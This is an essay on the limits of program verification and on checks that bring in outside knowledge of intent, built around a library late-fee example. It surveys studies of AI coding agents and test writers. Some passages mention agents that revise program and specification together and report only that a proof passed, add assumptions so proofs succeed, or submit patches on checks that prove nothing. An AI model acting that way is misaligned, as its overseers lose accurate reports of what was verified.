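If staff enter new members into the computer only on Fridays, someone who joins on Monday and returns an overdue book on Wednesday will pay a fee. The function still meets its specification, the proof is valid and the requirement is what the library wants. The mistake is in the domain knowledge, which no check of the code would cover.

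Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the conditions that Zave and Jackson set for finishing this work. Two of them are proofs. The first shows that the requirements (*R*) follow from the domain knowledge (*K*) and the specification (*S*). The second shows that *K* and *S* do not contradict each other, since a contradiction could make the first proof vacuous. Zave and Jackson also require that the customer accept the requirements and that someone confirm the domain knowledge is true, and they describe both checks as informal. De Millo and colleagues had wondered how an informal step could fit into a formal method. In this scheme, the informal step supplies *R* and *K*, two of the three parts of the proof.

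Zave sums up the paper by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a good specification lets a programmer build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A programmer who receives a wrong specification may therefore have no way to notice the error.

Critics of the scheme have mostly objected that it treats every acceptable solution as equally good. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) points out that the scheme contains no information for comparing solutions. The library might prefer a program that also explains each charge, but unless someone made this a requirement, a program without explanations satisfies the scheme just as well. Jureta considers adding a condition that no other acceptable specification meets more of the optional requirements, but checking that condition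 requires looking at more than one specification. Intent often includes preferences among acceptable programs, and a check that only passes or fails a single program cannot show that a better one was possible.

### Errors that the program and specification share

De Millo and colleagues also anticipated the third premise. They wrote that a proof has value "only if the specifications and the program are independently derived". They argued that this independence soon disappears in real projects, because when a program fails, programmers either change it using what they know of the specification or change the specification using what they have learned from the program. They did not object to such revisions and thought it would be absurd to forbid them.

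A specification has to be independent of the program to catch a misreading, but it can catch a typing error without being independent. Suppose the library's agent writes the function and the contract from the same misreading, but also types `max` instead of `min` in the function. A member who is three days late would then owe 20. The contract requires 6, so the proof fails and exposes the typing error, even though the contract is wrong about who should pay.

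A program and its specification can also share a mistake when nobody has misread anything. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, begins with an example from 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people who assessed the threat dismissed it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

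The system's designers had not thought of the moon. Smith argued that every program relies on a model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves out some details. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of this model. A proof compares the program with the specification but doesn't check the model against the world. Smith therefore saw no reason to think that proving the warning system correct would have revealed the problem. He wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

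The late-fee function also has a model, in which each borrower is either a member or a non-member for the whole loan. Neither the function nor its contract can represent a membership that lapses while a book is out. The same is true of the correct function and the contract that matches the library's request.

Smith also gave a smaller example, in which the specification leaves out something its author took for granted. A program has to split a number C into two factors, and the specification asks for numbers A and B such that `A × B = C`. Someone proves the program correct and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The author then rules out 1, but the program could still return −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 would exclude that answer, but then no program could meet the specification for 13, which is prime.

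Smith thought proofs had some use. He observed that people often find bugs while trying to prove a program correct, because they have to spell out the model. In a response titled *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) shared Smith's concern about failures like the moonrise alarm. He noted that recorded computer system failures range from mundane carelessness to subtle problems that only experience revealed.

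### A separate argument about physical machines

The best-known attack on verification concerns the physical machines that run programs, rather than intent. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which he called causal models of those structures. A running program's behaviour depends on a physical machine, and logic alone cannot establish how that machine will behave.

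Fetzer's objection is about the trusted base. It would no longer apply if the library had a computer that could never malfunction, but the function would still charge members.

Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a parody, saying the field did not claim to give an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims in their writings. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification can completely replace testing. That seems right, and few people would defend that view today.

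Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that real programs cannot be verified. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single step. But the example also shows that a proof can mean little when nobody has asked what the specification requires.

Nancy Leveson, who had run the anti-missile experiment with John Knight, was one of the ten who signed the reply to Fetzer. In a later magazine column, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that unsafe requirements cause virtually all accidents involving software. This is close to Smith's view and does not contradict the reply, which said that researchers had already carefully described the limits of proof.

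### Short specifications, second readers and single examples

The three premises leave room for several objections. One is that a specification can be much shorter than the program, so a person can review it even if the program is too long to read. This is true of many algorithms. A fast sorting program, for example, may be intricate, but its specification takes only a line or two.

Other programs offer no such saving. According to De Millo and colleagues, the payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for travelling uphill and another for downhill. Each rate is a separate decision that has to appear in both the specification and the program. They thought specifications of real systems were often about as large as the systems themselves. A recent essay, *The Specification Spectrum*, says that a formal specification for a messy application is often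 longer than the application and harder to write, but it gives no measurements. The late-fee function and its contract are both about three lines long, so a reviewer would save nothing by reading the contract instead of the code.

A short specification can also be hard to judge. Smith's specification for factors is a single line, and its author had to correct it more than once. Still, a page of requirements is a much better place to start looking for a misreading than a hundred pages of code.

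A second objection is that agreement between two statements is evidence. If two people who have never discussed the request both write that a member who is three days late owes 0, they have probably both understood it, because otherwise they both misread it in the same way. This evidence is weaker the more their errors are correlated, and even programmers who work apart sometimes make the same mistakes. But the conclusion is only that a pass alone does not establish correctness. Someone who also knows that the statement came from an independent reader can reasonably be much more confident.

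A third objection is that people can recognise a wrong answer without being able to state a complete rule. The user in Smith's example saw 1 and 14 and knew at once that something was missing. A librarian who saw a charge on a member's account would react the same way. In one of the 1979 letters, Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, wrote that neither testing nor proof can detect a mistake in a specification, but that users invariably notice it very quickly.

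A person who looks at an output and decides whether it is what they want is comparing the program with their intent directly, without a written statement in between. This is the best answer to the question of whether any check can reach intent. The argument applies only to automatic checks, so it does not rule this one out, but a person can check only the cases they see. Hill's experience was probably with programs whose users saw the results every day. At Thule, however, nobody could have objected to the system's response to the moon until the moon rose.

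### Intent that forms later

Sometimes people have not yet decided what they want the code to do. The librarians may never have considered what to charge a borrower whose membership lapses during a loan. Until the first case comes up and they choose a rule, there is no right fee for the function to return, so neither a test nor a proof could show that it returns the right one.

The request did not cover this case, so an agent that charged such a borrower nothing would have made a decision on the library's behalf, not misread the request. A test of that decision would pass, and nobody would learn from it that there had been a choice.

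This is a difficulty for Zave and Jackson's scheme, which requires the customer to confirm that the requirements as a whole express "all the customer's desires". That may be possible for a function with two inputs, but it is hard to imagine for a payroll system. Jureta describes the usual view in the field as more gradual, with engineers starting from incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise information and improving it at each step of the design.

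Smith raised the related problem that several people may want different things. In his example, the public wants peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do what the technician intended without doing anything the public wanted. Smith asked whose intention should count and left the question open. The same question applies to coding agents. If a library asks for a program, its director, desk staff and borrowers may disagree about late fees, so deferring to the people who asked may not settle what the program should do.

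Figures in Hill's letter suggest how much of the work on a program comes from wishes that its first version did not meet. In a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, staff spent 48% of their hours maintaining and improving existing programs. Improvements for users took 40% of that time, or about 19% of all working hours, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% of it, or about 8% of all hours. The survey is from 1978, and some of the improvements must have met needs that were new, or that users had known about from the start. But the figures fit the idea that people often work out what they want by using a program.

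### What changes when proofs are cheap

Some of the older arguments against verification depended on its cost. In 1979, Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. In 1985, Smith said the largest programs that could be verified were several hundred lines long. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever verify a system large enough to do a real job.

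Later work has undercut these claims. The verified part of the HACL\* cryptographic library has 245,000 lines, and ten agents built and verified a whole compression library. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a far larger proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

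In their social argument, De Millo and colleagues wrote that mathematicians' errors are corrected "not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians". But Axiom Math's project exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A machine-checked proof can also be useful without anyone reading it, because a program can check every step.

In their response to the 1979 letters, they also said there was no objective evidence that verification was as effective as even casual testing. The studies of compilers and distributed systems have since provided some. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019), one of the three, looked back on their paper with mixed feelings, but he still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" A reader raised the compiler study in a comment but conceded that the study did not show the specification to be correct.

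That question matters more as proofs get cheaper. When a proof cost $10,000 for two pages, the effort of reading the specification hardly mattered. If agents can supply the proof, reading the specification may be most of the work left for people. Maurer's offer required the customer to explain to him informally how the program worked, and he took no responsibility for errors in the programming language's manuals. An agent can remove most of the cost of the proof, but someone still has to explain the program, and the manuals can still be wrong.

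The classification theorem is a favourable case, because mathematicians have known for decades what it should say. Its formal version could still contain a wrong definition, but many experts can compare its definitions with published ones. A specification for a library's fees is new, and perhaps only one person will ever read it.

When proofs take little effort to produce, it is also harder to keep a specification independent of the program. The back-and-forth revision that De Millo and colleagues described took programmers days or weeks, and they would almost certainly have noticed that they were changing the specification. An agent can revise both the program and the specification many times in an hour and then report only that the proof succeeded.

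People may also miss what they would have learned about the problem by struggling with the proof, a benefit Smith valued. The engineers at Category Labs found the mistake in their first design this way. An agent that meets the same difficulty may instead add an assumption that makes the proof work, and the engineers would learn of the problem only if the agent told them or they noticed the assumption.

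## Checks that bring in information from outside the code

A check can expose a misreading of the request only if it uses information about the intent that the misreading has not affected. That information might come from the original request, read afresh by someone who has not seen the code, or from a bug report, an older program, a manual or the person who made the request. Longer test suites, higher coverage and completed proofs do not supply it by themselves.

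### Expected values from the requirement

The nearest source of outside information is the request for the program. Someone who has not seen the code, or a model in a new conversation, writes inputs and expected values from the request, and the tests then run on the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, such tests detected more faults than tests written with the faulty code in view.

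A test writer who cannot see any code has to work out every expected value, and often gets it wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, write five tests for each of 142 programming problems from the problem statement alone. Of the requested tests, 29% were fully correct. The model's test inputs exposed 12% of the wrong programs in the benchmark when paired with its own expected values, and would have exposed 24% with the correct ones.

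Training the model only to write correct tests raised the share of correct tests to 47%, but the model chose less revealing inputs. Even with perfect answers, those inputs could have exposed only 22% of the wrong programs. The model still exposed slightly more of them than before (14%), because more of its answers were right. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode, and a larger model that reasons first would presumably do better.

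Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, asked five models to write code that calculates the expected answer from a plain-language requirement. The best model agreed with the researchers' interpretation of the requirement on 89% of test cases on average, and the weakest on 66%. The models never saw the actual program, and four of the five agreed more with the researchers' interpretation than with the program. This was a pilot with ten bugs. The researchers also wrote each requirement after studying the developers' fix, so the requirements may have described the right behaviour more clearly than most requests do.

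A second reading fails when the second reader makes the same mistake, or when the request really does allow both interpretations.

### Telling an agent to write its tests first

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, adds just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. This did badly in Luu's Zstandard experiment, although it ought to help agents to have the expected values before there is any code to copy. Agents told to use it wrote twice as many tests as usual, yet a below-average share of their programs passed all the hidden tests. The instruction also underperformed when Luu had agents implement IMAP, an email protocol.

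Konstantinou and colleagues kept the faulty programs fixed and counted how many the tests detected, whereas Luu counted how many finished programs worked. Luu's count also depends on how well the agent writes code and what it does when a test fails.

They also changed different things. Konstantinou and colleagues hid the code from the test writer. Luu changed only the instruction. The same agent still read the specification and wrote both the tests and the program in one session, so an early misreading could affect both, whichever it wrote first. Many agents also did not really follow the instruction. The agent had a failing test before it wrote a substantial part of the program in only 67 of 160 runs, although this never happened in the runs without testing instructions.

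Tests written first may also miss the hard cases. Yossi Kreinin, commenting on Luu's results, suggested that people who have not yet written the code know less about where it is likely to go wrong. Luu's observations fit this. The test-first agents wrote more tests of the jump table, but they more often made all four streams identical, and their programs failed the hidden test of this feature more often. The other experiment's results also fit, since the tests written without the code detected more faults but often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently.

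It might therefore be best to choose inputs with the code in view, then get the expected values from someone who sees only those inputs and the requirement. Neither experiment tried this. The two steps would also have to be kept truly separate, which a prompt may not achieve. When Luu told agents to audit their finished code, 152 of 160 did, but they often repeated their original mistake in the audit. In 42 runs the agent handed the audit to a separate agent, and those runs scored worse, perhaps because agents did this mainly when they were already struggling.

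### A failure before the change and a pass after it

When the task is to fix a bug, the bug report is another source of information. The agent turns the report into a test and confirms that the test fails before editing the code. The same test should pass after the edit.

Suppose the library has been using the backwards function, and a member complains about a charge of 6 for a book three days late. The complaint gives the first of these tests, and the library's written rule gives the second:

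```python
assert late_fee(3, True) == 0
assert late_fee(3, False) == 6
```

Both tests fail on the old code, which returns 6 and 0. If the agent removes `not`, both pass. The second test matters because a function that charges nobody would pass the first. The agent's rewrite of the cap calculation would fail both tests, showing that it had not dealt with the complaint.

A failure on the old code shows that the test is sensitive to something the change affects, but not that the expected value is right. A test that wrongly checked for a member price of 5 would also fail at first, and the agent could then write code that charges 5.

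Xu and Wu tested whether agents would do better if they knew how their checks behaved on the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the 110 tasks twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the researchers' software reran every new check that passed on the original code and told the agent the result. If the check had passed there too, the message added that it "does not distinguish the two states" and suggested that the agent consider whether its checks were sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the second condition, the agent received a similar reminder without the result. In the third, it received no message.

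| Share of runs | No message | Plain reminder | Result on the old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a patch when all passing checks also passed on the old code | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one passing check that failed on the old code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Solved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Xu and Wu call the outcome in the first row evidence-inadequate closure. Telling the agent the result reduced its rate by 7.8 percentage points compared with the plain reminder, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is probably real. Before the trial, they set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The estimate is below that threshold but the interval includes it, so the effect's practical importance is uncertain.

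The agents did not detectably solve more tasks, possibly because the message adds no information about what the program should do. An agent learns from it whether its check is sensitive to the change, but must still work out the intended behavior from the bug report alone. If it misreads the report, it can write a test that fails before its change and passes after it.

The effect of the feedback also seems to depend on the model. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.6 Terra on 20 tasks, the plain reminder reduced inadequate closure by 7.5 points, and adding the result had no detectable further benefit. In another trial, Sol had to submit a plan first and complete a verification phase at the end. Without any messages, its rate of inadequate closure was 8.3%, compared with 18.9% on the same tasks in the ordinary setup. Both results are imprecise, but a reminder or a required final check is easy enough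 to try.

### Inputs on which the readings differ

A test can help settle how to read a request only if the possible readings give different answers. Finding such a test means listing the plausible readings, including ones that seem unlikely, and looking for an input that separates them. Someone who knows the intent then says which answer is right.

The library's rule is also ambiguous in at least one way, apart from the agent's mistake. "Up to a maximum of 20" presumably limits the fee, but it could instead limit the number of days that count, which would allow a fee of 40.

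| Borrower | Days late | Intended rule | Members and others swapped | Limit of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| member | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| member | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| non-member | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| non-member | 30 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The first row does not distinguish between the three readings, and the next two rows each give the same result for two of them. The last row gives a different result for each reading, so the agent could find out which one the library wants by asking the librarian a single question, "What does a non-member pay for a book that is 30 days late?" The boundary case of 10 days, which a careful tester might choose first, would not have revealed the second ambiguity.

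This takes very little of the librarian's time and gets information directly from the person who has it. It fails if nobody thinks of the right alternative. None of these readings covers a membership that lapses during a loan, so the question about 30 days would not bring that up. Agents may also fail to carry out the procedure. Luu wrote a skill telling them to do almost exactly this with Zstandard, and at least one agent identified the risk but then tested for it with a palindrome.

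If the agent answers its own question, the method adds much less. The agent may still notice that it had assumed one of several readings, but it has to choose between them with the same information as before.

### Older programs and documentation

An older program is useful if people have relied on it long enough to report its mistakes. The tester runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and examines every difference. The older program provides expected values for any number of inputs with almost no effort, which is why this method works so well for compilers and cryptographic libraries, where several mature implementations exist.

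If the library were replacing a system that charged the right people, the agent could run the new function on last year's loans and compare the results with the old system's charges. Every member with an overdue book would appear in the list of differences. If a change is meant to alter the rule, some differences are intended, and a librarian would have to go through them. The method also preserves old faults, and a new feature may have no older program to compare with.

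Documentation can supply general rules about how code should behave, and property-based testing looks for violations of such rules by running the code on many generated inputs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent, built partly at Anthropic, that looks for these rules in existing software. The agent reads a function's code, its documentation and the places that call it, then proposes properties and writes tests for them. When a test fails, it considers whether the code or the test is wrong, and when a test passes, it considers whether the test is trivial. It reports a bug only when it is confident that the fault is real.

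The researchers ran it on more than 100 Python packages and reviewed 50 of the 984 reports it produced. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth sending to the maintainers. When Claude scored all the reports with a rubric based on this review, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid and 81% were also worth sending.

One of the bugs was in NumPy, a library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although that distribution contains only positive ones. A test that used the function's recorded output as the expected result would have accepted them. The agent knew the distribution's mathematical definition, which doesn't depend on NumPy's code or documentation. NumPy's maintainers accepted the researchers' correction.

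The agent raised a false alarm about the `easter()` function in python-dateutil, a library for handling dates. It found that the function returned dates that were not Sundays for some years, but the maintainers replied that this was intended and resulted from the difference between two calendars. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can settle whether such behavior is a bug.

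Properties, like specifications, can be too weak. The researchers' sample test of a sorting function checks only for ascending order. The documentation that a property is based on also has to be independent of the mistake. "Members pay no late fee", taken from the library's website, gives a property that the backwards function breaks for any number of days from 1 up. If the agent had written the function's description from its own misreading, the property would probably be backwards too.

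### Testing a specification with examples

Examples can check specifications, not only programs. Lahiri's 2024 method needs only some inputs and their correct outputs. A verifier must first prove that the specification allows each correct output. The method then alters each output in up to five ways and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rules out.

One task is to find the elements that two lists share, and in an example the answer is 4, 5. The specification that reviewers had rated highly allows this answer and rules out 6, which is not in both lists. But it also allows 4 alone and 5 alone, and it scores only 0.6. GPT-4's misread specification for removing duplicates failed the first step because it did not allow the right output.

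The same would happen to the agent's late-fee contract. Given a member who is three days late and the correct fee of 0, the verifier would find that the contract requires 6. This check would not need the function, so it would not matter that the function and the contract agree.

Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' ratings. It also exposed mistakes in the examples for three tasks, where it reported a failure on a correct specification because someone had copied a value wrongly, such as 25 for the cube of 5. Wrong examples tend to cause a visible conflict like this, but uninformative ones don't. For instance, the backwards contract would have passed an example with a member who is zero days late.

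### Specifications in plain language

Another approach is to translate the specification back into ordinary language and compare it with the request. If one model reads both at once, the request may influence how it reads the specification, so *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first describes the specification in English without seeing the request. The second compares that description with the request and reports any difference in meaning.

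In one of their examples, a method should remove the first element of a list, but its contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which keeps everything except the last element. The first model correctly described the contract's result as "all elements except the last one", and the second identified this as the wrong end. The description of the agent's late-fee contract would be something like "members pay 2 per day up to 20, and everyone else pays nothing", which contradicts the request that members pay no late fee.

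The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Many of the mismatches came from deliberate alterations. The researchers also included rewrites that left the meaning unchanged, so that a model couldn't succeed just by noticing that a statement had been edited. In the Dafny part, all 182 faulty pairs still passed verification. Each score below averages the share of faithful statements that the method accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it disputes.

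| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with extra guidance | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |

The extra guidance lists harmless rewrites and common kinds of error. Because claimcheck's second model also receives it, the fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where the gain is 4 to 6 points, mostly from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck missed more of the unfaithful statements, disputing 88% of them compared with 96% for the single model with guidance. In a variant where the second model was also given the formal statement, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model, so blind translation may matter less as models improve.

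It is essential to compare the formal version with the original request. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to check that the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two versions agreed for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Disagreement is a useful warning, but they point out that both versions can agree and still be wrong. If the first translation wrongly requires members to pay, the English and the second translation will repeat the error. A round-trip test of a compressor and decompressor with matching faults has the same weakness.

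People can do the comparison themselves if the specification is readable enough. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an English-like formal language for Ansible, a system for configuring computers. The user describes a task, a program called Astrogator shows a formal version of it, and the user confirms or corrects that version. Astrogator then checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

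The benefit is clearest when the code contains a subtle error. Some generated programs that were meant to set a variable called `key` searched a settings file for a line beginning with `key` instead of `key=`, so they could have overwritten another variable called `keys`. A user who confirms "set `key` to this value" does not have to spot this error in the code.

The 83% and 92% measure how well Astrogator compares code with a formal description, not how often users spot a wrong description. A description may also be incomplete. An instruction to create a file at a certain location leaves out who should own the file, and a user who never thought about ownership may confirm the description anyway. Councilman and colleagues had to design the language and the checker specifically for Ansible, and they do not expect their checking method to work for every language.

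### Asking people to judge the tests

If a tool has taken its expected values from the code, a person can read each test and decide whether the value is right. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2017) measured how well this works with 54 graduate students, most of whom had at least six months of industrial experience. Each student judged 15 tests that Microsoft's IntelliTest had generated for one of two open-source libraries, each containing three faults added by the researchers.

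The students had the full source code and comments describing what each method should do, and they could run the tests. Running them helped little in judging the expected values, because IntelliTest had taken those values from the faulty program's own output. The median student accepted 33% of the tests that encoded a fault and rejected 25% of the correct ones. Only two students classified all 15 tests correctly. Each test took about two minutes on average, so a suite of 200 would take nearly seven hours.

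The results of such a review are hard to use because reviewers miss some wrong tests and flag some correct ones. If 10 tests out of 100 were wrong, a reviewer who made errors at the median rates would catch about 7 of them but would also flag about 23 of the 90 correct tests.

Some of the errors came from missing knowledge. In one test, the factorial of 171 was too large for the library to represent, so the library returned infinity. This was its normal behaviour, but the comments did not explain what should happen, and many students marked the test as wrong, probably because they expected an error. The students could think carefully about the code, but they had neither written nor used these libraries, so they often had no more information about the intended behaviour than a model would have had.

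Professional developers might do better, and faults in a familiar program might be easier to recognise, but the study still suggests that adding a human reviewer is not enough. A librarian who cannot read Python would probably judge "a member who is three days late pays 6" more reliably than a programmer who has never seen the library's rules. Showing the librarian five cases where plausible readings of the rules give different results would also be more sensible than showing 200 tests in the order the agent wrote them.

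### Rejecting wrong programs and accepting right ones

A fair score for a test suite has to measure both how many wrong programs it rejects and how many right programs it accepts. If only rejected wrong programs counted, a suite consisting of `assert False` would score perfectly, even though it also rejects every right program. A suite that accepts every program is equally useless.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, did this with 619 repair tasks and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for them. About a third of the patches were correct according to the benchmarks' official tests. Agents wrote a test suite for each task, and the researchers ran it on every patch for that task. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks in which a suite made no mistakes, meaning that it failed on the old code, passed on the developers' fix, rejected every wrong patch and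 accepted every correct one.

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks without any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is a strict standard because a single error fails a task, and the average task has about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches. The researchers had also removed tasks that were easy for all the models they tried. The middle columns are more useful for choosing a test writer. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected more of the wrong patches than any other test writer in the table, but it accepted only half of the correct ones.

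A task from Caddy, a web server, shows that one suite can make both kinds of mistake. Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, so it met the usual before-and-after standard. But it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and so accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, and so rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The bug report mentions neither point, so the official tests may be partly to blame, and a better test writer would have had to ask what the developers wanted.

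How much harm comes from rejecting correct patches depends on how the test results are used. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 patches are right, and that Sol's rates apply to them. Its tests would accept about 402 right patches and 23 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted patches would be right. That is good for someone who has many patches to choose from and can discard half of the right ones. But the tests would also reject about 398 right patches and 177 wrong ones, so 69% of the rejected patches would be right. An agent that changed the code after every failure would mostly be changing programs that already worked, and might break some of them to satisfy a wrong test.
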